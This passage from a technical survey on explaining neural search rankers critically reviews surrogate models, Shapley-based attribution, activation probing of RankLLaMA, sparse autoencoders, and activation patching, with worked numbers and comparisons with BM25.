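Suppose ColBERT gives five passages the scores 20, 18, 17, 15 and 12, and we use these scores as the gains in the NDCG formula. The ideal order has a DCG of 50.96. The reversed order, which gets every pair wrong, has a DCG of 45.45, so its NDCG is 0.89. The NDCG is still high because both orders contain the same five passages, and the gains and discounts vary too little for the order to matter much.

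Other definitions of the gains give very different results for the same five passages:

| Gains | Random order (average) | Reversed order | Middle three reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the top passage, 0 for the rest | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| The scores themselves | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| The scores minus the lowest score | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 2 to the power of the score, minus 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
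| *Kendall's tau, for comparison* | *0* | *−1* | *0.4* |

Sukherman and colleagues compare their NDCG of 0.99 with 0.59 for a random order, and note that the 0.59 assumes one relevant passage per query. They don't define the gains used to calculate the 0.99. If those gains are ColBERT's scores, the comparison is invalid, and a random order would get about 0.95. An order with the middle three passages reversed would have an NDCG of 0.99 and a tau of 0.4, very close to the values they report.

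The example's scores have a realistic spread. Their standard deviation is 2.7, and the published error and R² imply about 2.9 for ColBERT's scores over all pairs. But the 2.9 includes differences between queries, so the scores for a single query probably lie closer together, which would bring a random order even nearer to 0.99.

The 0.99 may also be based on a single relevant passage, the one that ColBERT scores highest. Failing to rank that passage first would then lower a query's score by at least 0.37, so the surrogate would have to rank it first for about 98% of queries. With a tau of only 0.38, it would also have to order the other four passages no better than chance. Graded gains seem much more likely, because features that pick the best of five almost every time should also help to order the rest. Either way, tau is the safer figure, and it shows moderate agreement.

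The R² may also overstate how well the surrogate distinguishes between passages. The random forest's predictions depended most on the average IDF of the query's terms and the query's length, which are the same for all five passages. The model trained on order relied more on features that compare the query with the passage, such as the similarity of their TF-IDF vectors.

Sukherman and colleagues acknowledge that using five candidates may inflate the NDCG, and that MS MARCO consists largely of short factual questions, for which matching words works well. They expect worse results on harder test sets. ColBERT, which is built on BERT, is also far smaller than the rankers discussed here. It has about 110 million parameters, and the smaller RankLLaMA has more than 60 times as many. Since ColBERT processes the query and document separately and compares them only at the end, it is probably easier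 to imitate than a cross-encoder of the same size.

### Trees and additive models

A random forest is itself hard to read, and Sukherman and colleagues needed a second explanation method to find out which features theirs used. A single decision tree is much clearer. It is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the document contains every query word and whether it has fewer than 100 words, and each path through them ends in a score. But a tree small enough to read gives only a few different scores, too few to order 100 documents well. The best tree-based rankers combine thousands of large trees, which *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes as virtually impossible for people to interpret.

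Zhuang and colleagues propose generalized additive models instead. Such a model has a separate function for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Each function in an additive model can have any shape, but since it depends on only one feature, a person can see from its graph what that feature contributes. BM25 without length correction (b = 0) is an additive model of the term counts. In the flea example, the function for "flea" gives 0, 4.55, 5.96 and 6.65 for zero, one, two and three occurrences. With length correction, the effect of a repeated term also depends on the document's length, and an additive model can't represent that interaction.

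Information about the query or the user needs different treatment. Adding a function of the time of day to every candidate's score would leave the order unchanged, just as adding the query's length does. Zhuang and colleagues therefore use this information to set weights:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_j w_j(q)\,f_j(x_j)$$

Someone searching for a hotel may care more about distance than someone searching for a convention centre, so the weight on distance can depend on the type of search. For any one search the weights are fixed, and the score is again a sum.

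The researchers train a small neural network for each function and then replace it with a few straight-line segments. The segments are faster to compute, lose little accuracy, and could be printed in a table. The models learn from relevance labels and are used directly as rankers, but the same form would also work as a surrogate if it were trained on a neural ranker's scores instead. It would be easier to check than a random forest, though it would still depend on someone thinking of the right features.

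### Rewriting the query for BM25

Some researchers keep BM25 unchanged and rewrite the query. If BM25 returns nearly the same list for the rewritten query as a neural ranker does for the original, the new words may indicate how the neural ranker interpreted the query. Each explanation applies to only one query.

Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, keep the original query and add words to it. Suppose a neural ranker orders three documents A, B, C. For each candidate word, one computes how far it favours the higher document in each pair under a simple ranker:

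| Word | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insect" | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| "larva" | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| Both | +1 | +3 | +2 |

Each word alone gets two pairs right, and together they get all three. Finding the best set of words is NP-hard, so Singh and Anand add one word at a time, always the one that corrects the most pairs. This shortcut can miss good sets, because a word that helps little alone may help a lot when combined with others.

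For the query "afghan flag", for example, one ranker's added words are "war", "america", "conflict", "soldier" and "defeat", and another's include "pole", "mast", "tourist" and "anthem". A user could tell from the first list that the first ranker probably learned from news about the war.

In *Explain like I am BM25*, Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023) build the whole query with a search that starts with an empty query and repeatedly adds or removes words. The words come from the neural ranker's top ten documents. After each change, the search runs BM25 and compares the new top ten with the neural ranker's. It continues from the best query so far and can return to an earlier one when further changes stop helping.

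Rank-biased overlap measures the agreement between two ranked lists. It is 1 for identical lists and gives the top positions more weight. On the DL19 queries, BM25 with the original queries has an overlap of 0.11 with monoT5. Rewriting the queries raises the overlap to 0.52, and the two lists then share about seven of their ten documents instead of three. BM25's NDCG@10 rises from 0.460 to 0.662, compared with 0.730 for monoT5.

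For the query "what is the most popular food in switzerland", the search produced "dish food includ serv switzerland vacherin" for monoT5 and "appenzel food german meat neighbor popular" for another neural system (words are cut to their stems). Vacherin and Appenzeller are Swiss cheeses. Llordes and colleagues take the difference to show that the two systems use different concepts.

There is reason to doubt this. The search picks words that retrieve the right documents, and a rare word such as "vacherin" does so whether or not monoT5 gave it any weight. The search also makes random choices, and many different queries might fit the list about equally well. Deleting "vacherin" from the passages and running monoT5 again would be an easy check.

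The overlap is also measured on the same ten documents that guided the search, so it doesn't show that the new query predicts how the neural ranker orders other documents. Singh and Anand try to limit this overfitting by including pairs of documents from further down the list. A stricter test would be to hold back some documents and check whether the new query orders them as the neural ranker does.

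### Measuring the effect of each word

Attribution methods run the ranker on many altered versions of an input, record how the ranking changes, and score each word or feature by its influence on that one ranking. Because they intervene on the input, they give some causal evidence about how the text affects the ranking.

Many of these methods use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Let v(S) be a measure of the result when only the features in S are present, out of m features in all. The Shapley value of feature i is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features:

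$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

For a model that outputs one number, v can be that number. A ranker outputs an order, so researchers have to decide how to turn a change in order into a number. They also have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022), *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) and *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) make these choices differently.

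| | What changes | Measure of the ranking | Rankers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-LIME | Word counts in the query and documents | Smooth approximations of NDCG and other ranking losses | BM25, BERT, T5 |
| RankingSHAP | The same features in every document, replaced with values from other data | Kendall's tau with the original order | Ensembles of decision trees |
| RankSHAP | Every occurrence of a word, deleted from the query and documents | NDCG, with the ranker's own scores as gains | BM25, BERT, T5, Llama 2 |

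Rank-LIME fits a linear model to the ranker's behaviour on slightly altered versions of the input and uses the linear model's weights, rather than Shapley values, as the explanation.

Heuss and colleagues show why the whole list matters with a simple program that ranks job applicants. The program cuts the score of most applicants who don't meet the job's requirements by 90%. If everyone on the list meets the requirements, that feature has no effect on the order, and its RankingSHAP value was near zero. It still came out as the most important feature when ordinary Shapley values were computed for each applicant's score and then averaged, because meeting the requirements was important for getting a high score.

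To test fidelity, Chowdhury and colleagues scored each document by summing the RankSHAP values of the words it contains, using only the seven most important words. They then compared the resulting order with the ranker's. For the top ten documents on MS MARCO, tau was 0.60 for a Llama 2 ranker, 0.59 for BERT and 0.63 for BM25. For the top 100 documents, tau for the Llama 2 ranker fell to 0.39.

BM25 has a simple formula, yet seven word weights recover its ranking only slightly better than they recover Llama 2's. Much of the error must therefore come from the form of the explanation, which ignores repeated words and document length and drops all but seven words. The similar figures are not evidence that the Llama 2 ranker is nearly as simple as BM25.

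Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. Thirty participants saw sets of five passages, each with a bar chart of word values, and tried to reproduce a BERT ranker's ordering of the passages. Their average tau was 0.56 with RankSHAP values and 0.23 with random values. People can therefore guess part of the order from the passages alone, but the RankSHAP values help considerably.

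### What attribution costs with a large ranker

Ten short passages can easily contain 300 different words, which form far too many subsets to test. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke et al., 2026) studies the related problem of computing exact Shapley-based scores for the weights in simple ranking functions. Even when the ranking is a weighted sum of columns, some versions are NP-hard. Random sampling gives a good approximation in reasonable time, and all practical methods depend on it.

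The RankSHAP experiments used up to 5,000 altered versions of each list. A pointwise ranker has to score every document in every version, so explaining the order of ten documents takes 50,000 model runs and explaining 100 documents takes 500,000. At 20 runs a second, a single query takes about 42 minutes with ten documents and seven hours with 100. A listwise ranker that fits ten documents into one prompt would need only 5,000 runs. With a commercial service, each version counts as a new query. At the prices Gruber reports, 5,000 queries cost about $14 with Voyage and $25 with Cohere.

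Using fewer samples saves money but makes the values less reliable. Heuss and colleagues list heavy computation as a limitation of RankingSHAP, even though their rankers had at most 136 features and ran far faster than a language model.

### Correlated features

Words that mean the same thing often occur together, and this distorts attribution. Suppose a ranker's list has a value of 0.5 without the words "car" and "automobile", and 0.9 with either or both. Whichever word is added first contributes 0.4 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.2. A word without synonyms that contributes 0.3 would rank above both, although the idea of a car contributes 0.4. With several synonyms, each word's share could be so small that none of the synonyms makes the list of seven words.

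Deleting one word can also produce text unlike any in the ranker's training data, so the change in its output may reflect the odd wording more than the missing word. Rank-LIME reduces this problem by measuring how word counts vary together in 1,000 training documents, then changing related words together. RankSHAP assumes that features are independent, which Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge may not hold.

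BM25, TF-IDF similarity and word overlap all measure much the same thing, so two equally accurate surrogates can assign them different importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that with such features, no importance ranking can simultaneously reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in a definite order. For two interchangeable features, the order can change in half of all retrainings. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets it surveyed.

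One solution is to train many surrogates from different random starting points and average the importance values, reporting a tie where the order changes between surrogates. Another is to treat all the word-matching features as one group. Either would be better than concluding from one surrogate that a ranker relies on TF-IDF similarity more than on BM25.

### Comparing language models with BM25 and MMR

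It is also possible to compare a ranker with simple rankers whose behaviour people already understand, without fitting anything. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, did this with three general language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5-mini. They compared the models with BM25 and with maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which balances relevance against repetition. MMR builds its list one document at a time, always choosing the document d with the highest

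$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(d)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(d,s)$$

where S contains the documents already chosen. Here rel is the BM25 score, sim is the overlap in words, and λ is 0.7.

Every ranker ordered the same eight news articles for each of 345 topics, so that the retriever would not affect the results. An editor had already grouped the articles by topic and written a summary for each topic, and the first sentence of the summary served as the query. Each language model received all eight articles in one prompt, each cut to 600 characters, with instructions to rank them by relevance.

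| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with BM25 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Kendall's tau with MMR | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Query words covered by the top 3, compared with BM25 | −0.090 | −0.057 | −0.050 |
| Query words covered by the top 3, compared with random order | +0.056 | +0.089 | +0.096 |
| Overlap among the top 5, compared with BM25 | −0.009 | −0.004 | +0.004 |
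| Overlap among the top 5, compared with random order | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.023 |

None of the models closely follows BM25 or MMR. Arat and Sefer also conclude that Llama tends to choose a more varied set of articles when it can choose five, while GPT chooses more repetitive ones.

Llama may appear to prefer variety simply because it makes more mistakes. Randomly chosen articles overlap less than relevant ones, and on every measure in the table, Llama is the closest to a random order and GPT the furthest from it. The order in which the models saw the articles could also have affected the rankings. The researchers shuffled the articles once for each topic and gave all three models the same order, but they didn't test other orders, which Gruber's results show can make a large difference. Measuring each model's agreement with itself on reshuffled articles would help to separate a consistent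 preference from noise.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 123 queries from later TREC Deep Learning tests, with 100 passages each. GPT-5.4-mini had an NDCG@5 of 0.679 and the six-layer MiniLM had 0.636, but they typically agreed on only about one of their top three passages. The researchers had chosen queries with at least five highly relevant passages, so two good rankers could easily pick different top threes. Still, as with BM25 and MiniLM, similar accuracy doesn't make one ranker a good surrogate for the other.

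### Surrogates for rankers with billions of parameters

Nobody appears to have published a readable surrogate that covers many queries for a ranker with 7 billion or more parameters. The RankSHAP results for Llama 2, whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters, come closest. But RankSHAP produces a separate set of word weights for each query, and those weights don't help predict rankings for other queries.

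*LURE-RAG* (2026) trains LambdaMART, a ranker made of many decision trees, to rank documents by how useful they are to a language model that answers questions. Word similarity was a strong signal there as well. Because the trees learn usefulness to the model, the experiment doesn't show how a language model would rank those documents.

Computing time can't be the reason for this gap. Scoring 100 candidates for each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 runs of a pointwise ranker, or about an hour and a half at 20 runs a second. That is a fifth of what RankSHAP needs to explain the order of 100 documents for one query. Anyone could repeat the ColBERT experiment with RankLLaMA, using 100 candidates instead of five and reporting tau for each query. Including BRIGHT would make the test much harder, because its relevant documents often share few words with the query, leaving few matches for word-matching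 features to measure.

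## Testing whether a ranker's activations encode known ranking features

A surrogate shows how well features such as BM25 and word overlap predict a ranker's scores. If the ranker's parameters are public, researchers can also test whether its activations encode these features. They fit a probe, a simple regression that predicts a chosen feature from the activations. If the probe predicts the feature accurately on new texts, the activations contain information about it.

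Probing takes far less computation than testing combinations of heads. One run per query-document pair yields the activations of every layer, and researchers can reuse them for any number of features.

### Building the probes

Chowdhury and colleagues probed four pointwise rankers: both sizes of RankLLaMA and the two rankers they had made from Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They took 500 MS MARCO queries, with BM25's top 100 documents for each, and recorded the residual stream after the MLP in every layer. In the 7B RankLLaMA, this gives 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. They averaged the activations over all input tokens, which left one vector per query-document pair at each layer. Taking the maximum instead of the average made little difference.

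They then calculated 26 features from the texts. Nineteen come from MSLR, a dataset for training rankers on hand-made features. These include BM25, document length, and the number and share of query terms that appear in the document. Others are sums, means, maxima and variances of TF over the query terms, some divided by document length or multiplied by IDF. In the flea example, document A contains both query terms and has a mean length-normalised TF of 0.1. Document B contains only one, but its mean is 0.25 because it is short and repeats "flea". The other seven are similarity scores, two of them based on BERT and T5, another older language model.

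For each feature, Chowdhury and colleagues put together more than 5,000 pairs with a balanced spread of values. They used 60% of the pairs to fit the probe and kept the rest for validation and testing. The probe was a Lasso regression, which in its usual form chooses the weights w and the constant c that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-c-w\cdot a_i\right)^2+\alpha\sum_j|w_j|$$

Here yᵢ is the feature's value for pair i and aᵢ is the averaged activation vector. The second term penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the neurons. The researchers set α to 0.1 and fitted a separate probe for each layer and feature, which comes to 832 probes for the 7B RankLLaMA. They measured success by R².

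### What the probes found

A feature counted as strongly present if its R² exceeded 0.85 in any layer, and as absent if its R² was below 0.1 in the final layer. The main results for the 7B RankLLaMA were:

| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Strongly present | Number and share of query terms covered, mean length-normalised TF, variance of TF*IDF |
| Partly present | Similarity scores from BERT and T5 (up to about 0.7), Euclidean score (up to about 0.6) |
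| Absent | BM25, document length, sums and maxima of TF, of length-normalised TF and of TF*IDF |

The four rankers gave similar results. For the number and share of query terms covered, each ranker's best R² was between 0.95 and 0.98. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that different models learn similar features given the same fine-tuning. This may be right, but the rankers would also give similar results if these features were easy to read from any language model that had processed the text.

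They repeated the test on scientific papers and on duplicate questions from Stack Overflow, a programming site. Three of the rankers gave much the same results as before. In the 13B RankLLaMA, the probes could read document length and the sum of TF on MS MARCO but not on the new material. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model overfitted to MS MARCO. If so, the overfitting did little harm to its ranking, since it ranks as well as the 7B model on BEIR. The probes themselves may have overfitted, because the larger model gives them 5,120 inputs instead of 4,096.

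Probes could also predict the sum of three of the strongly present features, as well as the square and cube of that sum. The result for the sum is almost automatic, because if one set of weights predicts feature f and another predicts feature g, adding the weights gives a probe for f + g. The results for the powers are weak evidence too. For a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight line predicts the square with an R² of 0.94 and the cube with an R² of 0.84. So these results don't show that the ranker calculates any of these combinations.

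### How to read a negative R²

Several of the absent features had a strongly negative R², which Chowdhury and colleagues mistakenly describe as a negative correlation between the feature and the activations. A negative R² means the probe's predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Suppose the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 11, 12 and 13. The correlation is perfect and positive, but R² is 1 − 300/2 = −149. If a neuron's activation always fell as the feature rose, the probe would give it a negative weight and could reach an R² of 1.

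Overfitting is a more likely cause of the negative values. With 5,000 pairs, a probe has 3,000 training examples and 4,096 weights, so it can fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new pairs. The penalty is supposed to prevent this, but its effect depends on the feature's units. A penalty of 0.1 is severe for a share between 0 and 1 and almost negligible for a length of 80 words, unless one rescales the features first.

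One pair of results suggests a problem with the regressions. The sum of length-normalised TF is the mean multiplied by the number of query terms. The probes predicted the mean well in every ranker, but their R² for the sum was close to zero in all four. The sum and the mean usually rise and fall together, so even a linear probe, which can't multiply two quantities, should have predicted the sum much better. Before concluding that a ranker lacks a feature, it would be worth trying several penalties and a probe that allows for interactions.

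### Whether the ranker uses what a probe finds

A high R² shows that information is present in the activations, but the ranker may not use it. For example, RankLLaMA's score depends only on the end marker's final-layer vector. The other tokens' final-layer vectors can't affect the score, yet they make up nearly all of the average that the probe reads. In earlier layers, attention heads can still move the information to the end marker, but a probe doesn't show whether they do.

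Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) decided against probing in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, a study of smaller cross-encoders, because probing results are hard to link to a model's actual mechanisms.

As a partial check, Chowdhury and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how much the final-layer neurons that corresponded to features with an R² above 0.85 contributed to the ranking. This method adds up the output's sensitivity to each neuron as the activations change from a baseline to their actual values. Across 100 query-document pairs per model, the chosen groups of neurons reached the 95th percentile of contributions in 79 pairs for the 7B RankLLaMA and 84 for the 13B. Randomly chosen groups should reach it in about five.

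That is good evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the features do, because superposition allows the same neurons to carry other information that affects the score. Lasso also tends to choose neurons whose values vary widely, since they need smaller weights, and such neurons may have large effects whatever they encode. A better test would remove only the direction that encodes a feature such as query-term coverage, then check whether the ranker still gives higher scores to documents that cover more of the query.

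### The missing controls

Chowdhury and colleagues report no probes of the language models before fine-tuning, of a network with random weights, or trained on shuffled feature values. Without probes of the models before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the information came from learning to rank or was already there. Probing a random network would show how much a probe can recover just because activations retain information about the input text. Shuffled values are unrelated to the activations, so a probe that predicted them on test data would point to a fault in the method.

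The researchers also don't mention keeping all of a query's documents in the same data split, the precaution described earlier for surrogates. If they skipped it, the results would be least reliable for features that depend heavily on the query, such as the number of query terms a document covers.

In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) probed six general language models of 4 to 9 billion parameters for relevance itself, as graded by human assessors. They separated their data by query and used activations at the last token before each model's answer. The probes did poorly in early layers and best in middle to late ones. In several models, the probes matched or beat the model's written relevance judgments.

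Part of that advantage probably comes from training on human labels, which teaches a probe how often to give each grade. The DL20 assessors gave the top grade to 5.7% of documents, but one of the models, Aya Expanse 8B, gave it to 37%. Correcting such a skew in grade frequencies improves agreement with the assessors even if the activations contain no information beyond the written judgment.

*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison with an untuned model. It compares the original Llama 2 7B with the 7B RankLLaMA, measuring attention instead of fitting probes. On lists of one relevant passage and 99 random ones, the original model had an NDCG of 0.199, about what a random order would get, and RankLLaMA had 0.911. The original model's low score doesn't rule out useful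 information in its activations, because the model had never learned to turn them into a relevance score.

Attention between identical words mostly fell after fine-tuning, especially from layer 11 on. This seems to suggest that RankLLaMA relies less on matching words, but the measure includes each token's attention to itself. Perlman and colleagues also used a narrower measure, which counted only attention from document words to identical query words. Changes in this measure correlated strongly with how much fine-tuning each group of layers improved the ranking (Spearman correlation of 0.92). Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19, and its changes correlated equally strongly with the improvement. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change how the model handles matching and rare words, although this evidence is also correlational.

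### Why BM25 may be missing

The probes found several of BM25's components but not BM25 itself. The components they found are summaries over the whole query, and a linear probe can't calculate BM25 from these because BM25 multiplies each term's IDF by that term's own TF fraction before adding the results. In the flea example, a document that contains only "flea" and one that contains only "cycle" each cover half the query, but BM25 gives "flea" about twice the weight.

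The labels are also a problem, because Chowdhury and colleagues calculated IDF from the 100 documents that BM25 had retrieved for each query, where the query's words are far more common than in the full collection. Under the IDF formula given earlier, a word in 90 of the 100 documents has an IDF of −2.15, although some implementations replace negative values. A pointwise ranker has no access to the other 99 documents, so it can't calculate this version of BM25 exactly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes read the variance of TF*IDF well, and it depends on the same IDF values.

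A ranker could compute something like BM25 in a form that averaged activations don't reveal. Lu and colleagues found a BM25-like computation in MiniLM by studying its attention heads. The negative result here therefore shows only that these probes could not decode this version of BM25 from the averaged activations.

If language models make poor use of BM25, giving them the scores should help. Seetharaman, Dhole and Bansal (2025) tested this in *InsertRank* by prompting four general models to rank whole lists, with each document's BM25 score next to it in the prompt. They used two benchmarks, BRIGHT and R2MED, a medical benchmark that also requires reasoning. The table gives average NDCG@10.

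| Model | BRIGHT, no scores | BRIGHT, with scores | R2MED, no scores | R2MED, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.334 | 0.345 | 0.480 | 0.484 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.293 | 0.341 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| GPT-4o | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.501 | 0.504 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.372 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.511 |

Every average improved, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much. The documents were already in BM25 order, so the models could infer most of this information from position, and the scores added only the size of the gaps between documents. With shuffled documents, adding the scores raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's NDCG from 0.285 to 0.322 on BRIGHT but lowered it from 0.488 to 0.445 on R2MED.

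These results are consistent with BM25 containing information that the models don't fully compute. They provide little evidence about RankLLaMA, a fine-tuned pointwise ranker. Seetharaman and colleagues cite earlier work closer to that case, in which fine-tuning a BERT cross-encoder with the BM25 score in its input improved its rankings. A simple check for RankLLaMA would be to add a small multiple of the BM25 score to RankLLaMA's score and see whether the rankings improve.

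### Features nobody named in advance

Chowdhury and colleagues hope eventually to catalogue all the features that matter to ranking models and add them to simpler statistical rankers. *How Relevance Emerges* (Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan, 2025) repeats this aim, but neither paper attempts it. The features in the MSLR dataset can't contribute much, because statistical rankers already use them. The catalogue would need to include new features, and probing can only test for features that somebody has already thought of.

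Sparse autoencoders, the networks mentioned earlier that break activations down into a dictionary of features, can search for new ones. In a common version, the network turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature values z and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z=\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b and c to make x̂ as close as possible to x over a large number of activations.

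In the earlier example, where two neurons store three features, an autoencoder with three entries and k = 1 could learn the three features' directions. For the activation (−0.5, 0.87), its first matrix gives about −0.5, 1 and −0.5. TopK keeps only the 1, correctly indicating that only the second feature is present, and the second matrix turns that 1 back into (−0.5, 0.87).

The entries have no names at first. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a standard way to label them. A language model receives ten phrases that activate an entry and ten that don't, and writes a short description of what the first ten have in common.

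A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the entries are the features the model uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this on a network whose true features were known. The autoencoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709.

No one appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a reranker. The closest work is on retrievers and on language models used as judges.

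### From discovered features back to BM25

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to putting discovered features into a simple ranker. They trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features on the token activations of three retrievers, using ordinary web text and no relevance labels. Then they ran BM25 with these features in place of words. A feature's term frequency in a document is the square root of its total activation over the document's tokens, and its IDF depends on how many documents activate it.

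| Model | Its own scoring, BEIR average | BM25 over its features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, not trained for retrieval | – | 0.245 |

BM25 on ordinary words scores 0.419. The BERT result is a kind of control the probing study lacks, and it suggests the useful features come from retrieval training. About a third of the entries respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", around a tenth to a narrow meaning, such as buying or purchasing, and most of the rest to a broad topic, such as archaeology.

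The result is a more accurate simple ranker, but it doesn't explain the retriever's ranking. Clavié and colleagues compared the new rankings with human labels, not with the retriever's scores. BM25 over Contriever's features does much better than Contriever itself, so the two must often order documents differently. As with the formulas for MiniLM, calculating the score requires running the neural model on the text.

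In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) used discovered features to explain individual medical search results. Their autoencoders, trained on relevance labels as well as reconstruction, convert the vector for a whole query or passage into a sparse list of feature values. A passage's score is the cosine similarity between its list and the query's. For the query "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", the table shows the four features that most separate a relevant passage, ranked first, from an irrelevant one, ranked sixth. The last two columns multiply the query's value for each feature by the passage's, without dividing by the lists' norms.

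| Feature | Query | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage | Query × relevant | Query × irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.184 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |

This is almost as easy to follow as BM25. The relevant passage ranks higher mainly because it is more strongly about quality of life and kidney stones. But the query has nothing to do with a pandemic, so the last label is probably too narrow for a feature that responds to impact in general. The explanation applies to the new retriever, which ranks by the sparse lists, but not necessarily to the original one.

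### Sparse autoencoders inside LLM judges

A language model that grades texts does much the same job as a pointwise ranker. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied two such judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, as they graded 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers ran the activations from just before each grade through existing sparse autoencoders and looked for features that were active more often on summaries experts rated highly, or on those they rated poorly.

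A late layer had 42 to 87 such features for each judge and criterion, compared with 2 to 5 when the expert ratings were shuffled. In seven of eight cases, probes that used only these features agreed with the experts better than the judge's own grade did. Part of the gain came from training on expert ratings, and a probe trained only on the judge's grades did worse. The largest difference was for fluency, where agreement with the experts was negative for the judges' grades and clearly positive for the probes.

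However, the features did not make the judges much easier to understand. For Gemma, the published labels of the selected features referred to numbers and code, not summary quality. Probes on the full activations did nearly as well as those on the features, so the autoencoder mostly reduced the number of inputs. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts which of two responses people prefer, and it got poor results when it used the feature values directly.

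*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also applies sparse autoencoders to the preferences of LLM judges, but it trains them on vectors from a separate embedding model, so its features describe the responses and not the judge's activations. Haldar and colleagues use the judge's own activations, but they never changed a feature to see whether the grade changed, so their results can't show that the judges use these features.

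## Recovering a scoring formula from a small ranker

Changing a ranker's activations can show whether it uses the information that probing finds, which probing alone can't do. The most complete study to use this approach examines the components of the twelve-layer MiniLM and arrives at a formula that closely resembles BM25. Its method builds on earlier work on a smaller retriever.

### Activation patching with one extra word

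In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) investigated which parts of the retriever TAS-B respond when a query word appears more often in a document. TAS-B has six layers, each with twelve attention heads, and processes the query and the document separately. Each text starts with a special CLS token, and the score is the dot product of the two final CLS vectors.

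Activation patching needs two inputs that differ only in the property of interest. Classical search research supplies suitable properties in the form of axioms, which are rules that a sensible ranking function should follow. One of them says that if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of a query word should score higher. For the query "average snowfall nyc", the researchers' example is a sentence about snowfall in New York with one word added at the end:

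- Baseline: "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. a"
- Perturbed: "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. snowfall"

The filler word "a" keeps the lengths equal. The test then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the baseline document and record the score.
2. Run it on the perturbed document, record the score and save every activation.
3. Run it on the baseline document again, but replace one activation with the saved one.

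The effect of the patch is the share of the score difference that it reproduces:

$$\text{Impact}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{perturbed}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the extra word raises the score from 90 to 94 and the patch alone raises it to 93, the impact is 0.75. An impact of 0 means the patched activation did not change the score. The impact can also be above 1 or below 0.

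Chen and colleagues started with about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, added a word to each query's top 100 documents, and kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most. This gives a clear signal but selects the queries for which word counts matter most.

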